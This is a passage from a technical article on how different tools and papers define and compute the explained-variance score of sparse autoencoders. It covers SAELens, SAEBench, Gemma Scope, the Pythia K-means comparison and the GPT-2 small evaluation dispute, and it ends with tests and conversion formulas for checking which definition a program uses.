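| SAELens and SAEBench, according to StefanHex | Mean | Sample | Squared error | Per token | – | Code of early 2025 |
| Weights & Biases | Mean | – | MSE | Once, as worded | – | Undated |
| Overcomplete's r2_score (Kempner Institute) | Mean | – | – | – | – | Undated |
| scikit-learn's r2_score | Mean | Data passed in | Squared error | Per coordinate | User's choice | Equal weights by default since 0.19 |
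| TorchMetrics (Lightning AI) | Mean | Data passed in | Variance of errors | Per coordinate | User's choice | Undated |
| Gao and colleagues | Mean | – | MSE | Once | – | 2024 |
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Mean | Dataset | MSE | Once | Beginning, end and padding tokens | 2024 |
| Engels and colleagues | Mean | Sample | Squared error | Per coordinate | First 200 positions | 2024 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues (training loss) | Mean | Batch | Squared error | Per batch | – | 2025 |
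| *Beyond Interpretability* | Mean | Batch | Squared error | Per batch | Not applicable | 2025 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Mean | – | MSE | Once as worded, probably per image | Not applicable | 2025 |
| Delisle and Tan | Mean | Training data | Squared error | Once | Varies by experiment | 2026 |
| Morelli and colleagues | Mean | Sample | MSE | Once | Not applicable | 2026 |
| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Mean | – | Variance of errors | Once | – | 2026 |
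| Grandien and colleagues | Vector's average coordinate | Each vector | Variance across the error's coordinates | Per data point | Not applicable | 2026 |
| *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* | Mean | – | Squared error | Once | – | 2026 |

### SAELens and SAEBench

The SAEBench formula matters because it is used to score so many SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin calls the suite the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs. According to the PyPI page *SAE Bench*, the suite accepts any SAE from SAELens, any SAE trained with the dictionary_learning library, and any custom SAE that has encoding and decoding functions. A research group can therefore define the FVU one way in its paper and get a SAEBench score that uses another definition.

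The evidence for the per-token formula is one line near the end of the evaluation code, which Heimersheim quoted:

torch.cat(metric_values).mean().item()

The variable metric_values is a list with one entry for each batch. The function torch.cat joins the entries into one list of numbers, and mean averages them. According to Heimersheim, earlier lines have already divided the squared errors by the squared distances from the mean, so this line averages the resulting ratios.

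With the four-token example in a single batch, the list would contain 0.889, 0.80, 0.80 and 0, and the line would return Dictionary A's per-token FVE of 0.622.

The SAELens code is easy to misread. A commenter linked to one line and objected that it summed the numerator and denominator separately. Heimersheim replied that the sum runs over the coordinates of each vector, not over the tokens. Both readings involve a sum followed by a division, but they differ in whether the sum leaves one number per token or one number in total.

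Joining the lists before averaging does have one advantage. Every token gets the same weight, so an incomplete last batch doesn't distort the score.

It is less clear which mean the program subtracts. Heimersheim's formula uses the mean of all the samples, but a program that stores finished ratios batch by batch has to use the mean of the current batch unless it obtains the dataset mean beforehand. The difference is tiny for large, well-mixed batches. In the four-token example, if tokens 1 and 4 are in one batch and tokens 2 and 3 are in the other, the ratios relative to the batch means are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, and the FVE falls from 0.622 to 0.375.

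The early GPT-2 report shows why a description in words isn't good evidence of what code does. Its wording, which comes from the account of SAELens developer Joseph Bloom, fits the pooled formula, but the code that Heimersheim examined used a per-token calculation. The report may describe different code or describe the per-token calculation loosely.

### Versions of the two tools

Heimersheim also wrote that he was in touch with the SAEBench team about changing the formula or offering both versions, and that he would probably propose the same for SAELens. The per-token description therefore applies to the code he read in 2025 and may not apply to later releases. SAELens and SAEBench are separate code bases, so they would have to be corrected separately.

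A date often isn't enough to identify the code. According to piwheels' release list, *sae-lens*, SAELens had five stable releases in one week of July 2025: 5.11.0 on the 12th, 6.0.0 on the 14th, 6.1.0 on the 16th, 6.2.0 on the 17th and 6.3.0 on the 18th. A paper that reports an explained variance "computed with SAELens in July 2025" could have used any of them. The list doesn't describe changes to the metric, so finding the formula requires the source code of the version used.

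The SAEBench benchmark and its Python package have separate version numbers. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta of the benchmark in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. PyPI lists a package numbered 0.6.0, which is not necessarily older than version 1.0 of the benchmark.

SAEBench has a separate branch, stable_paper_version, for reproducing the original results. It fixes the exact version of every dependency, while the main code continues to change as SAELens and other packages change. If the branch and the main code use different formulas for explained variance, they can give different values for the same SAE even when both run correctly.

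Comparing a new SAE's score with the saved results that SAEBench provides for its baseline SAEs can therefore be misleading. Suppose the per-token FVU at some layer is 1.2 times the pooled FVU, and a baseline SAE has a pooled FVU of 0.15. Its saved per-token FVU would be 0.18, so a new SAE with a pooled FVU of 0.16 would look better than the baseline, although it is worse. Running both SAEs through the same version of the code avoids this problem.

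### What the SAEBench paper measures

The main text of the SAEBench paper doesn't define explained variance. Karvonen and colleagues name two measures of reconstruction there, MSE and loss recovered, and give a formula for the second:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Each H is the language model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. H_orig is the loss with the original activations, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace them, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them.

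The formula can also be written as

loss recovered = 1 − (H* − H_orig) / (H₀ − H_orig)

which has the same structure as the FVE. The numerator of the fraction is the damage done by the SAE, and the denominator is the damage done by a baseline. The baseline here is zero, not the mean, so the choice between the two matters for this score as well.

For example, if the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 11.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss. If the baseline instead replaced every activation with the mean and gave a loss of 7.0, the score would be 95%, even though the SAE increases the loss by 0.2 in both cases. A baseline with a very high loss makes most SAEs look nearly perfect, although it doesn't change their order on a given layer.

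A paper could therefore report a centred FVE and a loss recovered relative to zero for the same SAE. The two percentages measure different things against different baselines, and either difference could cause a gap between them.

The dispute over per-token division doesn't affect the paper's main comparison of reconstruction quality, which uses loss recovered instead of explained variance. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, and the basic ReLU design recovered the least. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each token.) At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the differences were much smaller.

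### Scores recorded during training

Many explained variance scores come from training software, which records them automatically, rather than from benchmarks. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, lists explained variance among the metrics users can follow during training. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the Llamascopium library, does the same. Neither guide gives a formula in its section on logging, but both include example settings, which show how the two libraries' scores could differ even with the same formula.

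One difference between the SAELens and Llamascopium examples is how thoroughly they mix texts. Both draw batches of 4,096 tokens from a buffer, a temporary store of activations. The SAELens example keeps 64 batches in the buffer, or 262,144 tokens. It processes text in sequences of 256 tokens, so the buffer holds about 1,024 sequences, and two tokens in a batch rarely come from the same one. The Llamascopium example keeps four batches, or 16,384 tokens. If its sequences were 2,048 tokens long, the buffer would hold only eight, and about one in eight pairs of tokens in a batch would come from the same sequence.

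This matters if the logged score subtracts batch means. If tokens from the same sequence have a similarity ρ of 0.3, as in an earlier example, an FVE of 0.80 would still round to 0.80 in the SAELens setting but would fall to about 0.792 in the Llamascopium setting with eight sequences. The drop is small, but it is as large as some differences between SAE designs.

The Llamascopium guide strongly recommends running the language model at 16-bit precision, in either float16 or bfloat16, and its example uses float16. The two formats can produce slightly different activations at very large coordinates, because between 512 and 1,024, float16 numbers are 0.5 apart and bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart.

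The logged score may come from a slightly different SAE than the one researchers release. During training, a BatchTopK SAE chooses which latents to keep by comparing all tokens in the batch, so a token's reconstruction depends on the other tokens. Because this would be inconvenient in later use, SAELens saves such SAEs in JumpReLU form, which keeps every latent above a fixed threshold. The Llamascopium guide recommends the same conversion and sets the threshold to the average of the smallest positive latent values.

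A small example shows how the conversion can change the score. Take two batches of two tokens each, with one active latent allowed per token on average:

| Batch | Latents of one token | Latents of the other | Kept by BatchTopK | Smallest value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 1 and 0.5 | 5 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.4 and 1 | 2 and 0.3 | 2.4 and 2 | 2 |

The average of the two smallest values is 2.5. With that threshold, the SAE still keeps 5 and 3 but drops 2.4 and 2. L0 falls from 1 to 0.5, and the SAE now reconstructs both tokens in the second batch as just the fixed vector b′. With thousands of tokens per batch, the smallest value kept varies much less from batch to batch, so the effect should be far smaller. Even so, the final score and L0 in a training log are not measured on the converted SAE.

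Llamascopium also uses the same configuration for transcoders, which predict the activation at one place in the network from the activation at another. The configuration defines an SAE when the input and output locations are the same, and a transcoder when they differ. A transcoder's explained variance has to use the variance of the output activation, because that is what the transcoder predicts. Its score is not directly comparable with that of an SAE at either location, because an SAE's input is the same vector it has to reproduce.

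For SAEs trained with SAELens and shared on Hugging Face, readers can find many of these settings in cfg.json, which records the training configuration. The file can supply the context length and data set when a paper omits them, but an evaluation may have used different settings from training.

### Overcomplete

Overcomplete's r2_score function takes a batch of activations and their reconstructions and returns one number. Its Kempner Institute documentation puts the activations first, as scikit-learn does. If a user reversed the two inputs, the function would divide by the variance of the reconstructions instead of the variance of the activations. For Dictionary A, whose reconstructions have a total squared distance of 36 from their own mean, the pooled formula would then give 0.722 instead of 0.80.

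The documentation's usage example can help narrow down the formula. It fills both inputs with unrelated random numbers, 100 vectors of 10 coordinates each, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The average squared error in each coordinate is about 2, twice the variance, so the pooled and per-dimension formulas both give a score close to −1. The per-token formula gives about −1.3 on average, because vectors near the mean produce large ratios. One run is too noisy to be conclusive, but averaging many runs would show whether the function divides per token. The example can't distinguish the pooled formula from the per-dimension one, because all ten coordinates have the same variance.

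The library also has a function called relative_avg_l2_loss, documented as a relative reconstruction loss averaged across samples. Its name suggests that it divides the length of each error by the length of its activation. The function adds a small number, 0.000001 by default, to avoid dividing by zero. It is unclear whether it squares the lengths. Dictionary A's relative loss would be 0.331 without squaring and 0.130 with it, while its pooled uncentred FVU is 0.067. Subtracting each of these from 1 would give three different scores for "variance explained", none of them relative to the mean.

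Overcomplete's documentation says its l0 function returns the average number of zero elements, whereas L0 normally means the number of nonzero ones. For an SAE with 32 of its 4,096 latents active, the two counts are 4,064 and 32. The description may be a slip, but it is worth checking what the function counts, because a reconstruction score is hard to interpret if the L0 reported with it is wrong.

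### Gao and colleagues, and Gemma Scope

Gao and colleagues' normalized MSE and Gemma Scope's FVU use the same formula but apply it to different vectors. Gao and colleagues compute it on activations that each have length 1, while Gemma Scope scales all activations by a single factor, which doesn't change the FVU.

In the four-token example, which is an extreme case, scaling each activation to length 1 and its error by the same factor lowers Dictionary A's pooled FVE from 0.80 to −0.40. The token (10, 3), which supplied most of the variance, now has the same length as the others, and the scaled vectors all point in fairly similar directions, so they vary little. An SAE trained on the scaled vectors would make different errors, so the drop doesn't predict what would happen with real SAEs.

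Gemma Scope's scores also exclude beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. Delisle and Tan found that such tokens strongly affect the variance in Gemma-2-2B, so an evaluation of a Gemma Scope SAE that includes them is unlikely to reproduce the published figure.

The phrase "dataset mean" doesn't specify whether the mean also excludes those tokens. If the mean includes them, the FVE is too high, as in the four-token example after dropping (10, 3) but keeping the old mean.

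### Other papers

Engels and colleagues study some of the Gemma Scope SAEs but compute the FVE differently. They average R² over coordinates with equal weights, and they leave out the first 200 positions of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Leaving out those positions should lower the FVE. The equal weights could raise or lower it, depending on whether the SAE reconstructs low-variance coordinates better or worse than the others. Their score for an SAE can therefore differ from the one Gemma Scope published without either paper being wrong.

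Two 2026 papers use the same formula with different means. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training data. Morelli and colleagues use a different mean and report an FVU of 1.28 for the fine-tuned model. If they had used the training-data mean, that FVU would have been the same or lower.

*Beyond Interpretability* includes among its results a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) based on batch means, so reproducing it requires the batch size and the order of the images.

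## One dictionary, several published figures

Dictionary A's four errors are the same under every formula, but its FVE ranges from 0.375 to 0.933. In the two rows that use batch means, tokens 1 and 4 form one batch and tokens 2 and 3 form the other.

| FVE | Baseline | Numerator | Point of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.933 | Zero | Squared error | Once |
| 0.88 | Dataset mean | Variance of errors | Once |
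| 0.80 | Dataset mean | Squared error | Once |
| 0.706 | Batch means | Squared error | Once |
| 0.622 | Dataset mean | Squared error | Per token |
| 0.417 | Dataset mean | Squared error | Per coordinate |
| 0.375 | Batch means | Squared error | Per batch |

The FVU is 0.067 in the first row and 0.625 in the last, more than nine times as high. Researchers have found similar gaps with real SAEs, but there the text and the choice of tokens often differ as well as the formula.

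### K-means against the SAEs for Pythia-70M

An SAE can represent a 512-dimensional Pythia-70M activation with about 100 active latents and still explain most of the variance. Heimersheim first took this as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. He then considered a simpler explanation, that activations fall into clusters and SAEs exploit this. If so, an ordinary clustering method should do about as well.

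He compared K-means with SAEBench's SAEs for layers 3 and 4, using as many clusters as each SAE had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). He computed the clustering scores himself and copied the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs and their evaluation results. Both sets of scores came from OpenWebText, in contexts of 128 tokens, but the formulas differed. His code divided once, and he mistakenly did not subtract the mean, while the published scores were per-token FVEs.

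The first version of his post reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. The hybrid of PCA and clustering beat the SAEs at most values of L0. One reader called the result concerning.

Joshua Engels was suspicious of the results because K-means is roughly an SAE with one active latent, so an SAE with several should do at least as well. Heimersheim couldn't explain why TopK SAEs with k = 20 did so badly. Engels then ran his own clustering on Pythia and got an FVE of only 60%, which rose to 72% with Heimersheim's formula.

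Not subtracting the mean can account for that rise. The two FVUs are 0.40 and 0.28, and their ratio of 0.70 implies that the mean makes up 30% of the average squared length, the same share as in Heimersheim's logs for layer 4. But even with the same formula, Engels's score was at least 8 percentage points below Heimersheim's uncentred scores, so the clusters or the activations must have differed too.

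Subtracting the mean did not change Heimersheim's numbers much. In his list of corrections, he called the missing mean subtraction minor and the difference between the pooled and per-token formulas major.

The corrected K-means range, 72–87%, is the range of centred scores in his logs, so the "minor" correction caused the whole drop in the K-means scores. The "major" correction must have changed the SAE scores, because he switched the SAEs to the pooled formula instead of switching K-means to the per-token one. The comparison then turned in the SAEs' favour, which suggests that the per-token formula had understated their scores relative to the pooled one.

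The example below shows how the two errors could add up. It uses Heimersheim's K-means scores for layer 3 with 16,384 clusters, and a hypothetical SAE with a pooled FVE of 0.90 and a per-token FVU 1.5 times its pooled FVU.

| Corrections made | K-means | SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.85 | K-means ahead by 5.2 points |
| Mean subtracted for K-means | 0.874 | 0.85 | K-means ahead by 2.4 points |
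| Pooled formula for the SAE | 0.902 | 0.90 | K-means ahead by 0.2 points |
| Both | 0.874 | 0.90 | SAE ahead by 2.6 points |

In this example, neither correction alone reverses the ranking. That would fit Heimersheim's experience, in which fixing a real bug did not resolve the puzzle.

He also redrew the graph using the per-token formula for every method, and this version matched the scores on Neuronpedia. This is the best evidence that the formula caused the mismatch.

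The corrected results no longer support the post's original conclusion. K-means explains about as much variance as vanilla SAEs and clearly less than better SAEs, which often explain more than 90%. The hybrid method is about as good as vanilla SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, the clustering and SAE scores lie roughly on one line, so K-means does about as well as expected of an SAE with a single active latent. Heimersheim now regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and adds that the SAEs he tested may be weak.

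A rough check by Engels on GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. He scored both methods himself and found that 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, while an SAE with k = 32 explained about 95%.

How much should clustering explain in data that has no clusters? Heimersheim wanted to test this with random Gaussian data. A first attempt gave 70–85%, but he hadn't checked the code and told readers not to trust it. Information theory provides a limit. For Gaussian data with equal variance in r directions and none elsewhere, K clusters leave an FVU of at least

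K^(−2/r)

With 16,384 clusters and r = 512, the FVE can't exceed 3.7%. With r = 8, the limit is 91%. A score of 72–87% therefore rules out noise spread evenly over all 512 directions, but it doesn't show that the activations form clusters, because a smooth cloud of points that varies mainly along a few directions could score as high.

### Two evaluations of the GPT-2 small SAEs

Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one for each layer, with about 25,000 latents each. Neuronpedia lists the release date as February 2024. Sam Marks, a co-developer of the dictionary_learning library, scored the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with his own code. When his results differed from Bloom's, he repeated the test on OpenWebText, the text Bloom had used for training.

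| Layer | Measure | Bloom | Marks, first attempt | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variance explained | 98.4% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 1 | Latents that ever activate | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | Language model loss with reconstructions | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | Variance explained | 93.1% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 | L0 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| 7 | Latents that ever activate | 100% | 95% | 96% |
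| 7 | Language model loss with reconstructions | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

Bloom's and Marks's figures matched for L0 and for the average sum of the latents' values. Marks thought the differences in variance explained and in active latents were probably harmless, but the difference in loss alarmed him. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 with its original activations. The layer 1 SAE hardly changed the loss by Bloom's figures, but almost doubled it by Marks's.

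At layer 1, the drop in variance explained from 98.4% to 95% looks small, but the FVU tripled, from 0.016 to 0.05. At layer 7, the FVU doubled, from 0.07 to 0.14.

Marks noticed that Bloom's code did not subtract the mean before squaring the activations, which would inflate the variance explained. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake, corrected it and got very similar results. If this mistake alone explained the gap on OpenWebText, the mean would have to account for about 67% of the activations' average squared length at layer 1 and 51% at layer 7. Correcting it would then have changed Bloom's scores a great deal, so it can't have been the main cause of the gap.

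Bloom's and Marks's MSEs differed because Bloom normalized his by dividing it by the variance of the batch. Both programs averaged the squared error over the coordinates instead of summing it, so division by width could not explain the difference.

Marks concluded that MSE is hard to interpret and that it might be better to report only the percentage of variance explained. His results support the first point. On OpenWebText, his MSE was about 12 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 1 (0.81 against 0.069), but FVU was less than three times as high.

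Marks asked whether Bloom had included padding tokens when computing the loss, since they could make the loss look artificially good. Bloom answered that he used little padding and wondered whether Marks's data contained a lot of it.

A hook is the point in the network where a program reads the activations. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, so the SAE for layer 1 needs the output of the first transformer block, layer 0. Reading one block too late would have produced bad reconstructions. This explanation was unlikely, though, because Marks had already checked that his activations were identical to those from TransformerLens, the library Bloom's tutorial used, and the L0 values agreed closely.

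Marks counted active latents on only 8,192 tokens. Bloom objected that many latents activate on fewer than one token in 1,000. A latent that activates on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never appearing in such a sample, so Marks's figures for the percentage of latents that were active were too low, as Marks had expected. Bloom also worried that his own loss might have come from one small batch at the end of training, so he measured it again on more batches, and it was still low.

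Bloom loaded some of Marks's SAEs into his own code and got terrible results. At first he blamed a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder's fixed vector, but he withdrew that explanation after finding that his fix helped only some of the SAEs.

Logan Riggs, another interpretability researcher, found the main cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, while Marks had used texts of any length. The reconstructions became much worse beyond position 128. Once Marks restricted his test to 128 tokens, he could replicate Bloom's results.

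The likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the activation at each position, so training on 128 positions does not expose an SAE to the vectors for later ones. Marks's SAE for Pythia-70M, also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, did not get worse in this way. Pythia encodes positions with rotary embeddings, which generalise better to longer texts. Marks also considered another explanation, that he had trained on sequences of varying length.

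The exchange settled the dispute over the loss, but it did not establish how much each cause contributed to the gap in variance explained. Changing the text to OpenWebText closed 3 points of the 6.4-point gap at layer 1 and 4 points of the 11.1-point gap at layer 7. Context length probably accounts for much of the rest, because the SAE makes larger errors at late positions and because longer contexts contain a smaller share of first tokens, which can lower the pooled FVE. Neither Marks nor Bloom published centred scores for 128-token contexts to two or three digits, so the size of each effect is unknown.

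Both sets of scores were valid for their own conditions. Bloom's showed how well the SAEs did the task he had trained them for, and Marks's showed how well they would work for someone using them on ordinary long texts. Marks was unsure which to treat as standard and suggested reporting the loss under both conditions.

The way the loss is presented can also hide such problems. In the Weights & Biases report on the training runs, Bloom gives it as loss recovered, using deletion of the residual stream as the baseline. He cautions that this makes the autoencoders look better than they are, because deleting the whole residual stream is a much less sensible baseline than deleting the output of one MLP layer.

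### A Gemma Scope SAE on two scales

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection includes an SAE with 16,384 latents for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia identifies it by its release name, average_l0_82, which lists its L0 as 82. The evaluation results on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page include an explained variance of 0.75 and an L0 of 80.47.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the FVU of their own Gemma Scope SAEs. For the middle layers, they show it only as points on a graph with logarithmic axes and give no number for this SAE. Readers therefore can't subtract one published figure from the other, but they can still work out which differences could matter and in which direction.

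Other figures on the Neuronpedia page show how much the formula can do without any change of data. The average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions is 0.92, and the reconstructions are on average 0.92 times as long as the activations. For a vector with cosine c and length ratio r, the squared error as a share of the squared length is

1 − 2rc + r²

With both values at 0.92, this is 0.154, so the uncentred FVE is about 0.85.

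The MSE gives nearly the same answer. The page lists an MSE of 1.54 and an average activation length of 149. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so if the MSE is an average over coordinates, the summed error is about 3,550. Dividing by 149² gives 0.160, or an uncentred FVE of 0.84. If the MSE were a sum instead, the FVE would be above 0.999, which is inconsistent with the cosine similarity. These estimates use rounded averages, but they agree well. The same reconstructions therefore explain about 85% of the squared length and, according to the score on the page, 75% of the variance.

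The 0.75 appears under the heading "SAE Bench". Heimersheim's redrawn graph shows that the SAEBench scores on Neuronpedia for Pythia-70M were per-token scores. The score for the Gemma SAE is probably also per-token, unless it comes from a later version of the code. Lieberum and colleagues instead divide once, relative to the dataset mean. The table lists this and the other known differences.

| | Neuronpedia | Google DeepMind | Probable effect on Neuronpedia's FVE |
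|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Probably per token | Once | Lower |
| Text | The Pile | Text like the SAE's training data | Lower |
| Context length | Not stated for this score | 1,024 tokens | Higher if contexts are shorter |
| Special tokens | Not stated | Excluded | Small if per token |
| Sample | 4,096,000 tokens | At most 2,097,152 tokens | Negligible |

The choice of formula alone could account for a difference of several percentage points between the published figures. If the per-token FVU at this layer were 1.2 times the pooled FVU, an explained variance of 0.75 would correspond to a pooled FVE of 0.79; if it were 1.5 times, the pooled FVE would be 0.83. Heimersheim found that this factor differs even between neighbouring layers of one small model, so a factor measured on Pythia can't be assumed to hold for Gemma.

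The effect of the evaluation text is harder to estimate. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on eight parts of the Pile and found the best results on mathematics problems and the worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suggest that the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English. But they measured the increase in the language model's loss, not the FVU, so their results don't show how much to adjust a variance figure for the choice of text.

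Context length would work in the opposite direction. In the middle layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error is close to zero for the first few tokens of a text, then rises quickly and levels off. Lieberum and colleagues found similar curves for other models and layers. An evaluation on short contexts has a larger share of these early tokens. Several other tests on the Neuronpedia page use contexts of 128 tokens, but the page doesn't give the context length for the explained variance.

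Special tokens should matter little if the 0.75 is a per-token score, because a few extreme activations can't dominate its denominator. Suppose ordinary tokens have an FVU of 0.25, and one token in every 128 is a special token on which the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. The per-token FVU then rises only to 0.256, however far the special tokens are from the mean.

Numerical precision is unlikely to explain the differences between the published figures. Lieberum and colleagues saw a negligible change in the trade-off between loss and sparsity when they ran the language model and the SAEs in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision.

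The L0 values help a little in comparing the two samples because L0 doesn't depend on the formula for variance explained. They differ by only 2%, which suggests that the two samples activate a similar number of SAE features on average. But reconstruction could still differ greatly. Marks's and Bloom's L0 values on OpenWebText were within about 3% of each other, while their FVUs differed by a factor of two or three.

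The increase in the language model's loss would be a better control because it is a difference with no baseline to choose. On Neuronpedia, the loss is 2.94 with the original activations and 3.05 with the reconstructions, an increase of 0.11. If Google DeepMind's increase for the same SAE were also 0.11, a large gap in FVE would suggest that the formula was the cause. But Lieberum and colleagues show this increase only on a graph too. Matching the figures exactly would require their numerical values, along with the context length, token filter and code version used to compute the 0.75.

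## How to test, convert and report the figure

A printed formula doesn't always show how a program computed a score. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper on SAEs whose encoders compare activations with latents by cosine similarity, defines the FVE as 1 − E|x − x̂|²/Var(x). This looks like the pooled formula, but the paper also says the score is "computed per token and aggregated". That could mean that the program averages squared errors over tokens and then divides by the variance, or that it computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. The difference could matter because the encoders being compared use the length of the activation to different degrees, so they may make their errors on different tokens. Running the code on inputs with known answers shows which method it uses.

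### Tests with known answers

Each test gives the scoring code real activations and artificial reconstructions. The table lists the FVE that each formula should return on the four-token example. In the last row, tokens 1 and 4 form one batch and tokens 2 and 3 form the other.

| Formula | Dictionary A | Always the mean, (4, 3) | Always zero | Dictionary A plus (0, 2) | Dictionary A, axes rotated by 45° |
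|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled centred | 0.80 | 0 | −2 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Uncentred | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.827 | 0.933 |
| Residual variance | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Per token | 0.622 | 0 | −1.97 | −0.06 | 0.622 |
| Per dimension | 0.417 | 0 | −9.67 | −3.58 | 0.80 |
| Batch means, one division | 0.706 | −0.47 | −3.41 | 0.235 | 0.706 |

The best first test is to return the dataset mean for every token. Every formula that uses the dataset mean as its baseline gives 0, and the uncentred formula gives m. The test also catches coding mistakes. A program that averages the squared error over coordinates but sums the variance returns 1 − 1/d, which is 0.5 here and 0.9987 for GPT-2 small. One that divides by n − 1 only in the variance returns 1/n, or 0.25 here. If the two inputs are swapped, the program divides by the variance of a constant, which is zero. Most code then fails visibly,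 but scikit-learn's r2_score returns 0, which looks correct. Scoring dictionary A would reveal that mistake, since the result would be 0.722 instead of 0.80.

Returning zero for every token distinguishes the residual-variance formula, which gives 0, from the pooled centred formula, which gives −m/(1 − m). It doesn't distinguish the pooled formula from the per-token one on this data, because their scores of −2 and −1.97 happen to be close. If the code uses the pooled centred formula, you can also calculate m from the score z, which is useful when an evaluation tool doesn't print m. The conversion is m = z/(z − 1), so a score of −2 gives m = 0.667.

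Adding a constant vector to every reconstruction leaves only residual-variance scores unchanged. The vector should be large, because a small one can cancel the mean error, as (1, 0) does for Dictionary A. Its coordinates should also differ from each other, because the formula of Grandien and colleagues is unaffected by any error that is equal in all coordinates. To detect that formula, one can add a different number to each token's reconstruction, using the same number for all of its coordinates. Only that formula's score stays the same.

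Rotating the activations and reconstructions together changes only the per-dimension score. A random rotation works well for this test, but a 90-degree rotation of two axes just swaps the coordinates and leaves the per-dimension score unchanged. Stretching one coordinate changes only the pooled score. If the second coordinate of every activation and reconstruction is multiplied by 10, Dictionary A's pooled FVE drops to 0.16, while its per-dimension FVE stays at 0.417.

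A separate test shows whether a formula divides token by token. The test returns the mean activation for one token and the exact activation for every other token. A per-token formula then gives 1 − 1/n whichever token is chosen, which is 0.75 for the four tokens here. The pooled formula gives 0.28 if the token is (10, 3) and 0.92 if it is (2, 3). On a large sample, the test can return the mean for the tenth of tokens farthest from it. A per-token formula then gives 0.90, and a pooled formula gives a lower score because those tokens account for more than a tenth of the total squared distance from the mean.

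Regrouping tokens into different batches can show that a score depends on the batching. With tokens 1 and 2 in one batch and 3 and 4 in the other, the last row's 0.706 becomes 0.697, and a score that averages one ratio per batch goes from 0.375 to −4.08. In large, well-mixed batches the change may be too small to notice. A batch size of 1 gives a clearer result because each token equals its batch mean, which makes the denominator zero and the score undefined or enormous. This test should use stored reconstructions, because a BatchTopK SAE in training mode reconstructs a token differently when its batch changes.

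Several of these tests require no change to the evaluation code. SAEBench accepts custom SAEs, so a tester can supply a fake one that always decodes to the mean or to zero. Chanin tested other SAEBench metrics in a similar way, with deliberately broken SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept and never uses the decoder, so shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE barely changed the score (0.857, against 0.858 for the intact SAE).

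Reading the source code is quicker when it is available. A reader can find the line that does the division and check whether the code then averages over tokens, coordinates or batches.

### Converting between formulas

When two formulas have the same numerator, divide only once and use the same sample, multiplying the FVU by the old denominator and dividing by the new one converts it exactly. The table shows what this requires for each formula. All examples are Dictionary A's FVUs, and the third uses the shifted data from the discussion of training means.

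| Reported FVU | To get the pooled centred FVU | Extra figure needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | Divide by 1 − m | m | 0.067 / 0.333 = 0.20 |
| Batch means, one division | Multiply by V_within/V | Share of the variance within batches | 0.294 × 0.68 = 0.20 |
| Relative to the training mean ν | Multiply by 1 + \|μ − ν\|²/V | Distance between the two means, and V | 0.394 × 1.32 = 0.52 |
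| Residual variance | Add \|ē\|²/V | Mean error, and V | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 |

The conversion applies to the FVU, which is 1 minus the FVE. If a paper gives the MSE and the total variance, no conversion is needed, because the MSE divided by the total variance is the pooled centred FVU, provided that both are summed over coordinates or both are averaged over them.

Borrowing m from another source is risky. It has to come from the same model, layer, text and token filter.

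Per-token and per-dimension FVE cannot be calculated from the MSE, total variance, m and pooled FVE. Suppose another dictionary reconstructs tokens 2, 3 and 4 exactly and makes a squared error of 10 on token 1, all in the first coordinate. It matches Dictionary A on all four figures, but its per-token FVE is 0.931 instead of 0.622, and its per-dimension FVE is 0.896 instead of 0.417.

A per-token score can be converted to the pooled FVU if the paper also reports the covariance term from the earlier identity, Cov(r, t)/E[t], but anyone who can compute that term can compute the pooled FVU just as easily. Publishing each token's squared error and squared distance from the mean is more flexible, and takes about half a megabyte for 65,536 tokens at 32-bit precision. Converting a per-dimension score requires the error and variance of each coordinate, which is 768 pairs of numbers for GPT-2 small.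 Without this data, someone has to rerun the SAE on the activations.

If you know both scores for one SAE, you can sometimes use their ratio to estimate one score from the other for similar SAEs on the same layer, without rerunning the evaluation. The ratio may be roughly the same across such SAEs, as in Heimersheim's plots for Pythia-70M. The estimate is least reliable for SAEs that differ in how they treat activations with very large norms.

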